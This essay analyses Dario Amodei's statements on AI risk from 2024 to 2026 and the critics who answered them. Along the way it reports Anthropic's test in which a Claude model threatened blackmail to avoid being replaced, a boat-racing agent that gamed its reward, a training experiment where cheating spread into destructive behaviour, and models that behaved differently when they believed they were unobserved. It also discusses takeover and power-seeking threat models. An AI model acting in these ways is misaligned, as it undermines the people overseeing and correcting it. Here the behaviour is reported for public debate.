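Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI drew the angriest responses. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He replied to the plan that October in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). "Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a drug, and he thought Amodei's supporters were deluding themselves that the democracies could win such a race.

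Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", but Max Tegmark expected something closer to an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother. Tegmark argued that if the West tries to build AGI quickly to gain an advantage, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. Because he thought researchers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, he argued that the winner would probably build a system it could not control, which would take power from both governments. He called this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively once either crosses the finish line, and distinguished it from an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser.

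The argument depends on the claim that control will come too late, and Tegmark gave several reasons for it. AI companies spent far less on control than on capability. Most of their alignment work, in his view, trained models not to say bad things instead of making sure they did not want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. These were reasons for serious doubt in 2024, but they could not prove that nobody would find a method in time, and Tegmark himself claimed only that finding one was highly unlikely.

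Other critics thought the plan was dangerous even if the technology worked. Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher, pointed out that rival governments could answer with sanctions, cyber-attacks or blockades instead of giving in. He caricatured the plan as telling China's leaders about a strategy of "containment, regime change and hegemony" and politely asking them not to disrupt it. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, agreed and accused Anthropic of "warmongering rhetoric". The essayist T. Greer questioned whether liberal democracy would prevail even if everyone heard the truth, given how often it loses free elections around the world.

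The deeper disagreement may be over whether to fear runaway AI or permanent dictatorship more, as a commenter on Tegmark's post pointed out. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of doom at 5% to 25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. The second range is speculation, though it fits Amodei's open doubts about whether democracy will prevail. Racing could be reasonable for someone who held those odds, but not for someone who thought AGI would almost certainly escape control, since the democracies would lose as well.

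Tegmark's dispute with Amodei is most relevant to what people are willing to give up for safety, because someone who reads that the democracies must "scale quickly" may accept the danger and still refuse to slow down.

Tegmark's response was also hopeful. He proposed going "full steam ahead" with what he called tool AI, controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as finding medicines or preventing road deaths. Governments would set safety standards for these tools, as they do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could release AGI only after giving a numerical guarantee of its safety, much as jet engine makers have to show a failure rate, currently below 0.0001% per hour. For AGI that might be uncontrollable, he wanted the standards to cover development as well as release.

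Tegmark thought almost everything that excites people about AI could come from controllable tools, and that AGI would be worth the wait if it took another couple of decades. He and Amodei disagree about medicine as much as about safety, because Amodei's decade of cures depends on his "virtual biologist" rather than on a tool. Tegmark's delay would do patients little harm if controllable tools can deliver most of the same cures. Otherwise, many people would die waiting, and he gives no estimate of how many.

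## 2025: job-loss warnings and anger at being called a doomer

In 2024 Amodei wrote 14,000 words on the benefits of AI. In interviews the next year, he sometimes had to fit the benefits and a warning into one sentence. The best-known example appeared on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column headed "A white-collar bloodbath". He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and the budget is balanced, "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

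*Machines of Loving Grace* described dangers that could prevent the cures. In the 2025 warning, unemployment comes with the cures, because an AI that can do a cancer researcher's work can also do a junior lawyer's. In this scenario, a fifth of the workforce has no job even though the AI obeys its owners and nobody misuses it, so research on keeping AI under control would not help. Amodei's claim that the risks are "the only thing" between humanity and a good future doesn't fit this case, since the unemployment is part of that future.

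The sentence also obscures the fact that many people would lose their jobs years before cancer was cured. On the aggressive timeline in his 2024 essay, the medical advances would come between 2031 and 2036, whereas the job losses would come by 2030.

Amodei said he was speaking out because governments and AI companies were "sugar-coating" what was coming. Besides lost income, he worried about democracy, which he argued depends on ordinary people having some leverage because the economy needs their work. As one remedy he suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from each use of a model would go to the government to redistribute. He said this was against his own economic interest. Axios thought the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected, but at 3%, raising even $1 trillion a year would require annual AI revenue of $33 trillion, about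 as much as the whole American economy produces in a year. He said the technology could not be stopped, and compared it to a train that people could only steer, perhaps by 10 degrees.

Amodei called himself "not a doomsayer", but the headlines were about job losses. Tom's Hardware and The Decoder both quoted the sentence about cancer further down in their articles. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*, used the highest figure in his range and presented a possibility as a forecast. He had little reason to complain about the emphasis, since he had given the interview to raise an alarm and his talk of curing cancer was no longer new.

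A year later, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had been one of Silicon Valley's most prominent "doomsayers" on employment and was now changing his message. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which Fortune (2026) presented as a rebuttal of his boss. McCrory's finding counts against the fastest version of the forecast, but the slowest version allows until May 2030.

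### Jensen Huang's criticism

Two weeks after the jobs warning, a reporter at the VivaTech trade show in Paris asked Jensen Huang about it. Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI companies use. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, quotes him as saying Amodei believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang thought people who wanted AI to be safe should develop it in the open rather than "in a dark room". He expected AI to change every job and make some obsolete, but also to create many, because companies that become more productive hire more people.

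Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build AI safely, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei later called Huang's claim "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

Huang's remarks about Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether the forecast is right. If an AI model can do a junior analyst's work, the analyst's job is at risk whichever company sells the model. Huang's argument that productive companies hire more people is a serious objection to the forecast, and McCrory's finding gives it some support.

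Huang exaggerated about control, but Amodei does want to restrict who can build advanced AI. His plan for a coalition of democracies would keep the best chips from their adversaries, and in 2025 he campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports to China, where Nvidia wanted to sell. That summer, an Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape to their own advantage.

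### The death of his father

Amodei answered his critics most fully in an interview with Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter and podcast. Kantrowitz published a written profile on 29 July and the recording on 30 July. He asked Amodei what had got into him. Much of the reply was about AI's rapid progress, but the most personal part was about Amodei's father.

Riccardo Amodei, a leathersmith, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness that then killed about half of the people who had it. Within four years, a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure about 95% of patients. His son Dario had started graduate work in theoretical physics at Princeton and switched to biology because of the death. He later moved to AI because the problems of biology seemed to him "beyond human scale", needing hundreds or thousands of researchers who would struggle to combine what they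 knew.

Amodei told Kantrowitz that he gets "really angry" when someone calls him a doomer who wants to slow things down. He said his father "died because of cures that could have happened a few years" earlier. According to a transcript by The Singju Post, he then attacked the people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter. He said that their brains were "full of adrenaline", that he didn't get the sense they cared, and that they had no moral credibility when they called him a doomer. He added that he and Anthropic probably appreciated the benefits of AI "more than anyone" and had often explained them better than self-described optimists and accelerationists.

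His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI could cure diseases that now kill people, so every year of delay costs lives.
2. Amodei knows this from his own family, and he has described the benefits in more detail than most accelerationists have.
3. Someone who wants the cures that badly would not urge caution without a strong reason.
4. People should therefore take his warnings seriously, and accelerationists are wrong to call him a doomer.

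He never quite states the claim about caution, but his argument depends on it. It is a reasonable claim about his motives, because a man who lost his father a few years before the cure is unlikely to be careless about delaying medicine. The story is also a good answer to anyone who thinks he dislikes technology.

But it shows only that he is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about AI. The history of his father's disease is not evidence of whether an AI system will deceive the people who run it. Better evidence comes from tests such as the one Anthropic published with Claude 4 that May. The model had access to invented emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. That result is equally worrying whether the person reporting it likes or hates AI.

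The story also gives Amodei a reason to hurry. An accelerationist could tell it almost word for word and conclude that AI companies should go faster.

Kantrowitz asked whether Amodei's desire to have an impact could lead him to underrate the chance that nobody can control the technology. Amodei replied that Anthropic had become better at controlling its models with every release, and that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that control was impossible. He would rather AI were safe, because he wants the cures it could bring. That makes him more believable when he says AI is dangerous, but less believable when he says researchers can control it.

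The premise about accelerationists is even weaker. Amodei may well have written more carefully about the benefits than they have, and readers can check that by reading both. But the claim that they don't care about sick people is a guess, similar to the guesses about his own motives that had made him angry.

### Who he thinks the doomers are

Amodei accepted that "there are doomers out there", meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build powerful AI safely. He had looked at their arguments and thought them "gobbledygook", though he didn't discuss any of them. He agreed that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, but thought it was nonsense to claim a logical proof that nobody could make it safe. He was just as harsh about people "sitting on $20 trillion of capital" who wanted no regulation for ten years and accused anyone worried about safety of wanting to control the technology.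 He called both groups intellectually and morally unserious.

His definition covers few of the people who get called doomers. Even Max Tegmark had said only that researchers were highly unlikely to learn to control AGI in time.

The critics who angered Amodei defined a doomer differently, as someone who wants to slow AI down. In July 2025 he could also deny being a doomer in this sense. He told Kantrowitz he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down", because companies that invested in safety early could keep going. But he said he would call for slowing down "a lot" if AI made a few years' progress and researchers still had only the control methods of 2025. In September 2026 he did call for a slowdown, and he told the story of his father again.

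### A 25% chance of disaster

On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, the head of Axios asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

In June, another Axios *Behind the Curtain* column (2025) had already reported that he was on the record with a range of 10% to 25%, without saying when or where he had given it. He also mentioned "5 or 10%" in the Big Technology interview, but he was imitating critics who accuse him of rolling the dice. A year after the conference, Axios was still quoting the 25% figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave the 10% to 25% range and described it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". These reports don't show whether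 he had changed his mind, or whether he meant the same thing by disaster each time.

The two September figures add up to 100%, which excludes a mediocre outcome. In July, though, Amodei had put the chance that AI models would stop improving within two years at 20% or 25%, and said that everyone would then make fun of his warnings. A stall like that might bring neither disaster nor a cure for cancer. The September odds look like a quick answer on a stage, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but his 2024 essay had given no such odds.

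Amodei's odds make him an optimist in the sense that he expects a good outcome. But people do not normally accept a one in four chance of disaster because the other three chances are excellent. The June column had asked readers whether they would board a plane at odds like these, and then whether they would build one and let others on. The second question is harder for Amodei, because most of the people exposed to the risk from AI never agreed to take it.

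In the July interview, he answered that AI development is a "multi-step game" rather than a single gamble. At each step, Anthropic builds a more powerful model and tests it more intensively, and he speaks up more loudly when safety work falls behind. On this view, people can still change the odds, and optimism means trusting them to do so. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had reasoned similarly that year. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" but thought humanity would be more likely to rally against it as it grew.

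That is a coherent kind of optimism, but it makes the 25% hard to interpret, because Amodei didn't say what he assumed companies and governments would do. If he assumed they would do most of what he asks, the figure is alarming. If he assumed they would carry on as they are, there is more room for it to fall.

The hopeful 75% may also have made the 25% sound milder. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described him as giving the odds "blithely" and being more focused on the 75%. The writer understood that "really, really badly" could include threats to human existence, but still thought he didn't seem very worried. One writer's impression proves little, but people who notice his calm may conclude that they don't need to worry either.

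### October 2025: Clark, Sacks and the written reply

The dispute reached the White House in October through Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. Clark (2025) published a speech, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in *Import AI 431*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds they are clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light is on and the creatures are real.

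Clark meant something different by optimism than Amodei does, despite the similar-sounding title, and he didn't promise cures. He used the term for the view that people can build human-level AI, perhaps soon, and called those who think it impossible technology pessimists. He was also optimistic about getting AI to do what people want, though he added that success wasn't certain. His optimism about the pace of AI gave him more reason to be afraid, because faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

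Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles, repeatedly hitting the same target and setting itself on fire, because this scored points in a way that finishing the race did not. Amodei loved the boat because it explained the safety problem. Nine years later, Clark thought language models had the same problem, since developers also train them to pursue an imperfect measure of what the developers want. He also worried that AI was starting to write parts of the code for its successors.

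On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, replied to Clark on X. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

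Sacks could have found some support in Clark's speech. Clark wanted Anthropic to tell far more people what it was worried about, and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He openly hoped that public concern would lead to regulation. But he also wanted the public to force AI companies, including Anthropic, to publish data on lost jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems, which would be an odd request if the aim were to escape scrutiny.

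The charge about startups is weaker. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic might still gain a little, because it had already published a safety policy and some large rivals would have more work to do, but that advantage would not come from shutting out small competitors.

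*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) shows that several of the people who took sides had money at stake. Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who backed Sacks, owns a competing AI company. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, raised a more substantial objection, accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to write laws for the whole country.

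Amodei answered on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He began with the principle that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He agreed strongly with Vice President JD Vance that people should maximise the good uses of AI, such as breakthroughs in medicine, and minimise the harmful ones. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement. He also said the company had opposed only one proposal in Trump's budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

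The pairing was weakest here. Almost anyone could agree to more good and less harm, and the formula doesn't help when the two conflict, such as when a safety test would delay a useful medicine. Five weeks after putting the chance of disaster at one in four, Amodei gave no odds and said nothing about AI escaping human control. The danger he described in most detail was that China might get American chips.

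In his October statement, Amodei kept the medical breakthroughs but left out nearly everything that frightened him, whereas headlines in May had emphasized the job losses over the cancer cure. He was answering a political attack, and an administration that already suspected him of fear-mongering was unlikely to welcome another warning about the end of the world. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as an attempt to reassure the White House. Sacks was not won over for long, and he attacked Amodei again in 2026.

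## The January 2026 essay's argument against "doomerism"

Three months after a statement that left out most of what frightened him about AI, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is almost entirely about those fears. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a civilisation already past that stage, and he now wanted to "jolt people awake" to the dangers of getting there.

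Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in about 2027. Its people think ten times as fast as everyone else. He sorts the risks that would worry the adviser into five classes and proposes defences against each.

| Class of risk | What Amodei fears | Main defences he proposes |
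|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems with aims of their own take over the world or destroy humanity | Training that shapes a model's character; research that looks inside models; monitoring; laws that make companies disclose problems |
| Misuse for destruction | A disturbed person with no training gets step-by-step help with a biological weapon | Filters that block such help; screening of DNA orders; faster vaccines and cleaner air |
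| Misuse for seizing power | A government, above all China's, or an AI company uses AI to dominate everyone else | No advanced chips for China; AI for the defence of democracies, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda at home |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, and fortunes large enough to undermine democracy | Better data on jobs; donations from the rich; government intervention |
| Indirect effects | Biology advances too fast, AI distorts people's lives, or people lose their sense of purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps people foresee and prevent such problems |

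Amodei would address the first two classes through voluntary action by AI companies and light laws that require every large developer to disclose what it finds. He would add heavier rules only if the disclosures produced stronger evidence of danger. He wants to intervene "as surgically as possible" because laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right.

The essay spends only a few sentences on the good future. Amodei thinks that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and that a "hugely better world" would follow. He refers readers to the 2024 essay for the details.

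Before describing the risks, Amodei sets out three rules for discussing them: "avoid doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty and intervene surgically. The first rule annoyed several people who share his worries. Mowshowitz thought the essay was good in many ways, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic, but he wrote that Amodei was "at his weakest" when criticising people more worried than he was.

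### Two meanings of one word

In the narrow sense, doomerism is the belief that doom is inevitable, which Amodei calls both false and self-fulfilling. He does not explain why it would be self-fulfilling, but presumably people who believe it will stop trying to prevent doom. In the broad sense, doomerism means "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way".

A footnote connects this to the 2024 essay, where he complained about people who talk of AI like prophets of salvation. He writes that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". The comparison works well for people who are certain of either outcome, because they have no reason to do practical work such as safety research if it can't change the result.

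But the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Someone who wrongly expects salvation may help to build a system that kills people, while someone who wrongly expects doom may delay medicines. Amodei has good reason to take such delays seriously, because his father died a few years before a cure. But extinction, unlike a delay, would be permanent. Mowshowitz accused him of "asymmetric bothsidesism", an attempt to look like the sensible middle ground in a dispute where the two sides are not equally wrong. Amodei also criticises the other side, and calls it absurd for American policymakers to dismiss the danger.

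The narrow and broad senses also describe different people. Someone can calmly calculate a 90% chance of disaster, while someone else preaches about a 5% chance. Because Amodei uses one word for both senses, readers can easily think he is accusing anyone with a high estimate of fanaticism. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, made this objection. He agreed that some people who think the risk is very high are unreasonable and sensationalist, but he said that this does not make the high estimate unreasonable.

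Mowshowitz was blunter and called the word a slur, or at least a personal attack used in place of an argument. He thought "quasi-religious" served to lower the status of people more worried than Amodei and to protect Amodei from the same insult. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that Amodei never says whom he means. Stewart thought this gave Amodei deniability, since nobody can show that he has misrepresented an opponent he hasn't named. *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira's conversation with Stewart about the essay, has a section titled "Character Assassination & Low Blows".

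Amodei says that "many people" have thought about AI risk in a sober and analytic way for years, so worried readers need not take his criticism of doomerism as aimed at them. But he gives no examples of either sober thinkers or doomers, and he later attributes a particular technical argument to people who "adopt the doomerism I described above". That argument has serious defenders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, so his criticism of how some people discuss AI risk becomes a criticism of a school of thought.

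### Did alarming language cause the backlash?

Amodei supports his rule with a short history of the debate. It amounts to four claims:

1. When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention, often by posting sensational claims on social media.
2. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.
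3. This made a backlash inevitable, and the issue became polarised and gridlocked.
4. Sober, factual discussion is better able to survive such changes of fashion, so people should discuss AI risk that way.

Amodei calls the first claim "my impression". Some sensational accounts surely attracted large audiences, but the best-known warnings of 2023 were the pause letter and the extinction statement, the second of which Amodei signed. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, argues that technology leaders do not realise how much fear they spread while "cosplaying as solemn x-risk sages" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). On his account, executives such as Amodei were among the alarming voices.

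The second claim is partly right. Mowshowitz, who is hardly neutral, concedes that the pause letter was a mistake and says he thought so at the time. He also thinks some proposed laws set their computing-power thresholds too low and would have covered AI models that were too small. He argues that every important cause has people who overreach, and that most of those worried about AI have been "extraordinarily restrained".

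The complaint about language has some basis too. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue largely through parables and give one of the book's three parts to a story about a fictional AI named Sable. The book came out after the period Amodei describes, but it is the sort of writing he has in mind, and it may well put off readers who want experimental results. However, critics mocked the extinction statement within hours, even though it contained no religion or science fiction.

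The argument depends on the third claim, because alarming language matters politically only if it caused the backlash. The timing fits, since Andreessen attacked the AI "cult" soon after the two public statements, and religious-sounding language made that insult easier to use. But effective accelerationism began in 2022, before worry about AI peaked, and commercial interests and wider grievances in the technology industry also contributed to the dispute.

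Accelerationists have also used religious language, yet they gained influence. Mowshowitz points out that Andreessen has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. If such language discredits those who use it, Andreessen's side evidently had other advantages.

Money was probably one cause of the backlash. Mowshowitz blames it mainly on a "coordinated effort by power and economic interests". He also blames the passage of time, because people who hear a warning and then survive for a few years tend to conclude that it was exaggerated. He asserts this about as briefly as Amodei asserts the opposite. But Amodei supports him at the end of the essay, writing that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and that this makes even the simplest restraints hard to pass. Legislators would face the same lobbying and the same promise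 of growth even if every safety advocate, on social media and elsewhere, had written soberly.

The change of government and competition with China may also explain the shift in policy. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 with advisers who were hostile to AI regulation, and a new government can change policy for reasons unrelated to how campaigners talk. Officials who fear that China will overtake the United States also have a reason to resist anything that slows American companies. Amodei encouraged that fear when he argued in October 2024 that democracies must build AI quickly to stay ahead.

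"Polarised and gridlocked" is also too simple a description. The Senate voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws, and California and New York passed laws that Anthropic supported. In a footnote, Amodei says that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI risks, and he calls this concern a "backlash" that gives him hope. So the shift he regrets took place mostly among politicians and technologists. If alarming language had discredited the warnings in general, the public would probably have stopped worrying too, although many people worry about jobs rather than extinction.

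Showing that tone did the damage would require better evidence, such as interviews with the officials who changed their minds, or an experiment that gave similar politicians calm and alarming versions of the same warning. Amodei cites no such evidence. Alarming language probably gave opponents useful quotations and put off some potential allies, but the timing alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

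Anthropic is the obvious test of the fourth claim, since Amodei says in another footnote that the company made the same "judicious and evidence-based" case whether or not the subject was popular. Its approach helped to pass the two state laws, but Amodei admits that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected even its "seemingly common-sense proposals", such as limits on chip exports. Despite the company's measured tone, David Sacks accused it in October 2025 of fear-mongering, a charge that Amodei thinks sensational people brought on themselves.

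Using sober language may still be good advice, because it helps people state what they know accurately and notice when they are wrong, whether or not it helps them politically.

### A real risk that nobody can prove

Amodei also thinks misalignment is a real risk, and he rejects two opposite views of it. This claim is about AI itself, so it could be right even if he is wrong about the backlash.

Amodei disputes the view that AI will never do anything dangerous unless someone asks it to, just as a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't attack its owner. He attributes this view to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Amodei answers that companies "grow" AI models more than they build them, and that models already do many things nobody asked for.

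The other view is that powerful AI will inevitably seize control. The usual argument is that developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power is a strategy that helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns that power is useful in general, applies the lesson to the real world and takes power from people. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that its supporters mistake for proof. After more than ten years of working with AI systems, he distrusts neat stories about how training will turn out.

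He particularly objects to what he calls the hidden assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than this. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from it. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal.

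Amodei instead makes a more modest argument. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive, so a sufficiently capable model could be an "existential danger" even if nobody can predict how it would go wrong. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in its training data, or decide that people deserve extermination for the way they treat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a human.

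AI models can misbehave for odd reasons. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat during training but put it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks Claude had concluded it was a "bad person" and acted accordingly. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the implication that cheating made Claude bad. They told it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments.

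The cheating experiment is better evidence than the blackmail test, which critics have called artificial. Amodei replies that real training might contain similar traps that nobody notices until too late. His reply is fair for the cheating experiment, which used Anthropic's real training environments. It is less convincing for the blackmail test, which examined how a finished model might behave at work, where realism matters.

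Testing may not catch such problems either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell it was being tested. Another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested.

Amodei concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He denies that anyone can derive a high probability by pure reasoning, but he could still think the probability is high for other reasons. Later he goes further and rejects the claim that "something will go wrong by default". He calls the probability "measurable" but gives no estimate.

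### Has he described the opposing view correctly?

Mowshowitz called the remark about a single narrow goal a clear strawman, and quoted Yudkowsky's reply that he and others had talked about an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. Adding more goals does not remove the reason to seek power. An AI that assigns two points to each paperclip, three to each staple and 1,000 to each giant mechanical clock still scores higher if it controls more metal, energy and factories.

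A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended Amodei against the charge. The commenter argued that an AI that tires of some goals sooner than others will end up turning almost everything into whatever it tires of most slowly, so it would look monomaniacal whatever its goals were. In the commenter's view, Amodei's real mistake was to call the idea a hidden assumption when its supporters had argued for it at length.

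Yudkowsky's reply addresses how many goals an AI has, but not Amodei's other objection in the same sentence, that the argument assumes an AI will pursue its goals in a "clean, consequentialist manner", always choosing whatever action best achieves them. A human programmer can agree that ruling the world would slightly improve the odds of finishing a piece of software without being tempted to try. If training produces AI systems like that programmer, we can predict little about what they will do from the fact that power is useful.

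Mowshowitz expects this to change as AI improves. He thinks the psychological complexity of present models compensates for their limits, so a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more like an ideal planner. He adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules could also conclude that it should become more powerful. Greenblatt argues that AI systems may soon do most AI research and improve very quickly, in which case experiments on today's models would reveal little about their successors. He thinks today's methods would probably fail on systems vastly more capable than people, and that Amodei does not address this possibility.

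Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how much to rely on theory. He distrusts it and trusts experiments on existing models. His critics think the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet, on which nobody can experiment. If they are right, some theory is unavoidable, and calling their argument "overly theoretical" does not answer it. On Amodei's view, though, they may be making confident claims about machines that nobody will ever build.

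Mowshowitz and Greenblatt are both more frightened than Amodei even though they expect powerful AI to arrive later, so excitement about the speed of AI does not explain the difference. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it by the end of 2027 at less than 10%, and Greenblatt thinks there is about a 25% chance within three years.

### What the argument leaves people free to propose

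The label also affects which policies seem reasonable. If demands for drastic action count as a symptom of doomerism, a politician who wants to look sensible will avoid them. Shapira and Stewart discussed the charge that Amodei was shifting the "Overton Window", the range of ideas people consider acceptable, in the wrong direction.

Stewart's most specific criticism, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that the burden of proof has shifted from showing that AI is safe to showing that it is dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that people should act as if AI might be very hard to make safe until they had enough evidence that it was not. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would have to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

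Amodei partly answers this by saying that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept large burdens voluntarily, but that a law imposes burdens on people who do not believe in the risk. It is reasonable to demand more evidence before coercing others than before restraining oneself. But Anthropic's own work also affects people who never agreed to it, because they too would suffer if an AI system escaped control.

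Amodei's plan may also take too long. He wants disclosure laws to produce evidence that can guide stricter laws, but if powerful AI arrives as soon as he thinks it could, there might be time for one round of legislation at most. Stewart complained that AI companies predict superhuman machines within years while implying that there is plenty of time for trial and error.

Amodei sees a "decent chance" that much more significant action will become necessary, and says that strong evidence of risk should lead to strong rules. He also proposes denying China chips for a few years so that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully. But he dismisses a substantial slowdown as untenable, though he had softened this position by September. Mowshowitz read the essay's ending as a commitment to keep racing, and said he broadly agreed on this point with Greenblatt, Oliver Habryka and Daniel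 Kokotajlo, who wrote the month-by-month forecast *AI 2027*.

Amodei's objection to fatalism also applies to his own pessimism about a slowdown. If believing doom is inevitable discourages people from preventing it, believing a slowdown is impossible discourages them from negotiating one. He has reasons for his pessimism, chiefly that he sees no way to enforce an agreement with China, but people who despair of controlling AI have reasons too. Greenblatt thinks the two countries could verify a deal, for instance by each destroying much of its computing power, though he does not expect politicians to try.

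Greenblatt also wished Amodei had separated what a sensible government would do from what present politicians might accept. A reader cannot tell whether Amodei wants only modest rules because he thinks the danger justifies no more, or because he thinks asking for more would fail. Someone who judges the danger by these modest proposals will underestimate how worried Amodei is.

### The hopes of the people he criticises

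Like Amodei, the people he calls doomers want a wonderful future, as do many others given that label. Emmett Shear hoped for great benefits from technology, and so did Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter.

Mowshowitz is in some ways more enthusiastic than Amodei. He writes that if people can stay alive and in control, AI will create enough wealth for everyone to live in material abundance. Amodei worries that much longer lives might make people unstable or hungry for power. Mowshowitz thinks this worry is closer to science fiction than anything the leading safety advocates have said, and he points out that the present alternative is a "planetary death rate of 100%". He argues that stories punish characters who want to live forever partly because people need to feel better about growing old and dying.

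Amodei and critics such as Mowshowitz disagree about how likely disaster is, how well current safety methods will work, and how much people should give up to prevent it. Amodei's hopes for AI are not evidence on any of these questions. Anyone who trusts him because he wants to cure cancer should trust Mowshowitz for the same reason, and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's plan is inadequate.

Amodei may gain trust from the contrast with doomers. Mowshowitz linked to a summary of the essay with three million views, and complained that it presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Readers who picture doomers as people without hope will find Amodei unusually balanced. His rule against doomerism makes that picture more familiar. This may help people believe his warnings, but also make them less likely to listen to anyone who asks for more than he does.

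### The essay by its own standard

Amodei objects to language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but his essay uses both kinds. It opens with aliens, describes the arrival of AI as a "rite of passage" that will test humanity, and closes by imagining the same test on thousands of worlds. He titles the first chapter on risk "I'm sorry, Dave", after a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His name for the indirect effects of AI, "black seas of infinity", comes from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. He also says that the choice between a beautiful society and "slavery and destruction" will depend on "our spirit and our soul".

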